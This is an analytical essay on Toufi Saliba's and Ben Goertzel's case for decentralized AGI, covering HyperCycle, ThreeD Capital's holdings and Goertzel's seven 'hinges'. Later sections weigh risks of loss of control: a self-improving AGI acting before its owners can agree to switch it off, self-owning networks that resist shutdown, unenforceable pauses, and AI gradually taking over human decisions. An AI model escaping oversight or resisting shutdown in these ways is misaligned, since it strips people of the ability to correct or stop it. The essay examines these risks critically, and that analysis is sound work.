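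ThreeD Capital, a Canadian investment firm that congratulated HyperCycle on the Korean venture, disclosed that it owned HyperCycle tokens, nodes, node factories and ANFEs. In unaudited results for the end of December 2025, ThreeD Capital (2026) valued all its digital assets, across every project, at 2.6 million Canadian dollars. Even if those assets were all node factories, there would be fewer than 530 of them at $5,000 each. The firm doesn't disclose how many it has, and it may count some of them under its other investments, so its accounts can't establish a fair price.

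## How did Saliba come to speak on AGI safety, and what is the argument?

Saliba came to AGI safety through computer security. At an industry summit in Dubai in late 2017, he spoke about decentralized governance for self-driving cars and other autonomous AI. Under this kind of governance, no single party can take control of a system or change its rules. He told Telecom Review that he hoped people would take the idea more seriously as part of security.

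At the time, he chaired the Practitioners Board Conference Committee of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large international society for computer scientists. In the same interview he said "I co-chair the ACM", which makes his post sound much bigger than it was. He also founded AiDecentralized under the ACM's name, an initiative to bring AI developers together with blockchain programmers and cryptographers.

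### From the ACM to the IEEE

In early 2018 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, published Saliba's article *Is Blockchain a branch of AI* ahead of its AI for Good summit in Geneva. Saliba asks readers to suppose that developers make an AI good for every human being, then pass control to someone who changes the "good" part. He argues that a central control system can't work because someone will eventually exploit it. He writes that all sides in a war tend to think their intentions are good, so he doubts that even 300 top AI scientists in Geneva could be sure their "AI for Good" was good for everyone.

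His model for an alternative was Bitcoin, which he described as a form of artificial life that owns itself. Millions of people work on it because it rewards them, and it resists attacks without anyone in charge. He asked whether other autonomous AI systems could learn from it.

Saliba was on the summit's programme for 15 May 2018, in a session on safe and secure AI. The moderator, the engineer Thomas Wiegand, opened ITU's *Panel 4* (2018) by asking the audience to imagine someone hacking up to a million self-driving cars. Saliba's article also raises the danger of an attack by someone who already controls the system, whom defences against outside hackers wouldn't stop.

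A week later AiDecentralized held its first summit, in Toronto. According to ITBusiness.ca, one of Saliba's three stated goals was to keep the future of humanity free from centralized control over AI. At the summit, he and Goertzel announced the Decentralized AI Alliance, an industry group for projects that combine AI with blockchains. In Crowdfund Insider's *SingularityNET and AI Decentralized Create New Industry Group*, Goertzel calls it a movement to take control of AI away from a handful of big technology companies and governments. Saliba put more emphasis on money, saying in Associations Now's *New Alliance Aims to Decentralize AI With Blockchain* (2018) that the founders were creating financial incentives for people to build AI that serves the greater good.

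The alliance's organisers met in Hong Kong in March 2018, so Saliba and Goertzel were working together at least three years before the 2021 conference where they discussed HyperCycle. Goertzel became the alliance's chairman, according to a Milken Institute biography, and Saliba's biography on an IEEE website lists him as its president.

They had also tried to combine their technologies. In November 2019 they presented Todalarity, a joint venture to help about 100 AI start-ups connect their products to TODA and SingularityNET. The Cryptonomist reported that SingularityNET's agents already used TODA in place of Ethereum in a working prototype. Goertzel therefore knew TODA well by the time of the 2021 conference.

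Saliba's other professional post was at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which publishes many of the technical standards that computers and networks follow. His title varies by source. Rutt introduced him as global chair for "internet protocols for AI security", while the CoinDesk biography gives "Internal Protocols". The IEEE's website calls him the founding global chair of AI standards "for all humankind". The post was in a special interest group of the IEEE's Technology and Engineering Management Society, and it did not put him in charge of all the IEEE's AI standards.

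In *Global AI Standards*, Saliba describes the group's aim as AI that nobody can repurpose or turn against people without their consent. He hoped to achieve this without new regulation, through voluntary standards that software would have to meet to find users. The group does not appear to have published any standards. IEEE TEMS's *Technical Activities* lists four technical committees, none devoted to AI security, and its *Committees* for 2026 does not name Saliba. A special interest group could exist outside both lists, but there is little sign that this one is still active.

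### The argument for decentralized AGI

By 2024 Saliba was applying the same reasoning to AGI. That February he gave a talk called "AGI's Missing Ingredient is almost here" at the Beneficial AGI Summit in Panama City, which Goertzel opened. According to BGI Summit's *Agenda*, he also joined a panel on decentralized technology, and HyperCycle sponsored the closing party. The missing ingredient was presumably HyperCycle's network, since his 2024 CoinDesk biography describes his work on the internet of AI in almost the same words. His company sells access to the network, so he stands to gain if people accept his safety argument.

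He gave a fuller version that September on The Jim Rutt Show. It has four main premises:

1. AGI is a machine that can improve itself without human help. If someone asked what it needed to become ten times faster, it might answer "10 days and a billion dollars". People could then ask the improved machine the same question.
2. Anyone who controls such a machine alone has enormous power over everyone else.
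3. No single owner can turn a network with many owners to its own ends.
4. Profit will draw AI developers, and even the largest companies, into such a network, so the whole world will reach AGI together.

To illustrate the danger of a single controller, Saliba imagined an organisation that controls an AI a trillion times more intelligent than all of humanity and decides to eliminate people with beards. The AI would find plenty of ways to do it. But if the AI belonged to the whole world, he argued, nobody could persuade it to carry out such a plan, because no two people agree on what "ethics" means.

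Saliba thinks AGI will come from many specialised agents that hire each other for tasks such as recognising a voice or reading a scanned page. He doesn't expect a large language model to become AGI on its own. In his example, a Chinese owner has the program that turns camera images into 3D objects, an American owner has the perception program, and German owners have the translators. He compared these programs to the parts of a body and said that no single owner would control the whole.

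Agents that hire each other can do more together than alone, just as people in an economy can. But this is different from the self-improvement in Saliba's definition. That would require at least one agent that could design better AI, and he didn't explain how a market for translation and voice recognition would produce one. If one did appear, its owner might prefer to let it improve itself in private.

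### Could one owner still misuse the network?

The argument is strongest when the threat is someone who takes over an AI and changes its purpose. If a system can act only when many independent owners agree, one bad owner can't redirect it.

However, in HyperCycle's network, as Saliba describes it, agents buy services from each other without any agreement between their owners. To find people with beards, someone could pay one agent to search photographs and another to match faces to names, without telling either owner why. Each would see only a small, ordinary job. The safeguard would work only if the agents knew the overall purpose and refused to help, and even then it would fail if the buyer could find another supplier.

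Saliba also told Rutt that decentralized governance is not the same as democracy. He expects the "entire global economy" to steer the system, which presumably gives the most influence to those with the most money. Ownership could become concentrated too. In his example of a successful translation agent, almost everyone who needs a translation uses the same one. And however many nodes Microsoft ran, one company would still control them all.

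Saliba's evidence that people want decentralized AI is thin. *Blockshow 2019* (Cacioli, 2019) describes a straw poll he took at a blockchain conference. He asked the audience to imagine a weekly pill that would connect them to the internet and make them superintelligent. Nobody said they would take it if a central agency could override it, but an overwhelming majority said they would take a decentralized version. Saliba concluded that there was demand for decentralized AI, and therefore profit in it.

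People at a blockchain conference are more likely than most to favour decentralization, and they could raise a hand without giving anything up. But Saliba also drew a comparison with smartphones in the same talk, saying that a central agency can control today's phones and that people who resisted buying one soon found themselves uncompetitive. If he is right, people will accept central control when a product is useful enough.

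### Would the AI itself be safe?

An AGI could also be dangerous by pursuing harmful goals that none of its owners chose. AI safety researchers call this misalignment, and Saliba says much less about it than about misuse. On the IEEE website, he distinguishes his work from efforts to stop AI from getting rid of humanity. His group wanted to stop some humans from using AI to attack others. By the time he spoke to Rutt, he was claiming that decentralization would make AGI itself safer, but he had not added an argument about its goals.

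The beard example assumes that people have to persuade the AI before it acts. A machine that can improve itself without humans might act before they do. People's disagreement would then be a weakness again, because owners in many countries would have to agree to switch it off. The qualities Saliba admired in Bitcoin in 2018 would also be serious faults in a dangerous AI, because a system that owns itself, resists attacks and pays people to keep it running would be hard to stop.

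At the Panama summit, Anders Sandberg of the University of Oxford raised a problem that could remain even if AI systems do what people want. He suggested that AI may come to run markets, laws and other institutions better than people can. It would then be rational to hand over more and more decisions, until human autonomy was no longer necessary. The problem applies directly to an economy in which AI agents hire and pay each other.

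Wood and Angelica (2024) report in *From AGI to BGI* that "defend" and "decentralize" were both popular ideas at the summit, but that participants were very unsure what they implied. Wood was an adviser to SingularityNET.

### Which kind of AGI will come first?

A decentralized AGI offers little protection if a company or government builds its own first. Rutt raised this with Saliba, and said Goertzel had admitted there was no guarantee that a decentralized AGI would come before one built by Google, the Chinese army or the US National Security Agency. Saliba replied that he was optimistic because he worked on the network and knew how fast it could progress, but he gave no figures.

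His definition of AGI makes this harder for him. If a machine needs only time and resources to improve itself, whoever can spend the most has an advantage. A large technology company or a government can afford a billion dollars, but a network of small owners would have to raise the money and agree on which machine to spend it on.

Saliba also told Rutt he would bet his life that AGI would arrive before 2029, the date predicted by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. He said it was "already almost there". That deadline is now just over two years away, and the forecast looks less extreme than it did in 2024. In *Avoiding AGI Catastrophe, Part 1*, Goertzel writes that each generation of AI coding agents now helps to build the next. He sees this as an early stage of self-improvement, though "not fully there yet".

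But the strongest AI systems still come from centralized companies. Goertzel describes Anthropic and OpenAI as two of the most influential AI labs in the world. He says only that his own team may not be far from outperforming the big companies' language models in some practical ways. Saliba hopes the whole world will get to AGI first, but his forecast makes that less likely, because decentralized projects have very little time to catch up if AGI arrives before 2029.

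### Goertzel's fuller case

Goertzel defends decentralization more carefully than Saliba does. He accepts that it isn't automatically safe and argues that its value depends on seven conditions, which he calls "hinges". He then applies them to Hyperon, the AI framework his team is building, which would run on a decentralized network called ASI Chain.

| Hinge | Question | Goertzel's answer for Hyperon |
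|---|---|---|
| Chokepoint | Does AGI need giant computers that governments could monitor? | No, it can run on scattered, ordinary machines. |
| Observability | Can people see what the AI is doing and whether it is rewriting itself? | Yes, much of its reasoning consists of steps that people can read. |
| Takeoff | Will self-improvement be gradual or sudden? | Nobody knows, but people could follow the changes as they happen. |
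| Forkability | Can someone take a copy and use it alone? | They can copy the code, but they lose the network's shared knowledge. |
| Lead-scaling | Will the network stay ahead of a breakaway copy? | Yes, because more participants improve it faster. |
| Offence and defence | Does an early lead help attackers or defenders more? | Many independent observers help defenders, but some harm is irreversible. |
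| Stewardship | Are those in charge well-meaning and competent? | The network would reflect its participants' aims, within constitutional limits. |

Goertzel has a better answer to the problem of misalignment, one that doesn't assume an AI with many owners will have safe goals. He wants people to be able to read the AI's reasoning and notice dangerous changes, and he says Hyperon's design should help it keep its original goals as it modifies itself. He also doesn't require full agreement with human values, and would accept an AI with strange values of its own as long as it never destroys or egregiously harms humanity.

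Much of this doesn't carry over to HyperCycle. A HyperCycle node can run any AI program, including a language model whose reasoning is hard to inspect. Private payments and anonymous agents could also make it harder to tell what a group of agents is doing.

Goertzel also acknowledges weak points in his case. An AI one-tenth as intelligent as the shared network might be able to help terrorists make a biological weapon, and no network could undo the weapon's release. A determined state might rebuild enough of the network's advantages for itself. He warns that the largest token holders could capture a system that gives them more votes, and he calls this an unsolved engineering problem.

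If AGI needs giant data centres, governments can find them and may be able to enforce a pause, an option that Anthropic wants to preserve. Goertzel says Hyperon would make such a pause unenforceable because AGI would no longer depend on those data centres. But this would also remove one of the few ways to stop a dangerous AGI, including Hyperon if it turned out to be unsafe. His best reply is that AI capabilities spread within months whoever leads, so it is safer if people can inspect the system that spreads. That is a reasonable bet if AGI can run on ordinary machines, but a much worse one if AGI would otherwise have stayed in a few large data centres.
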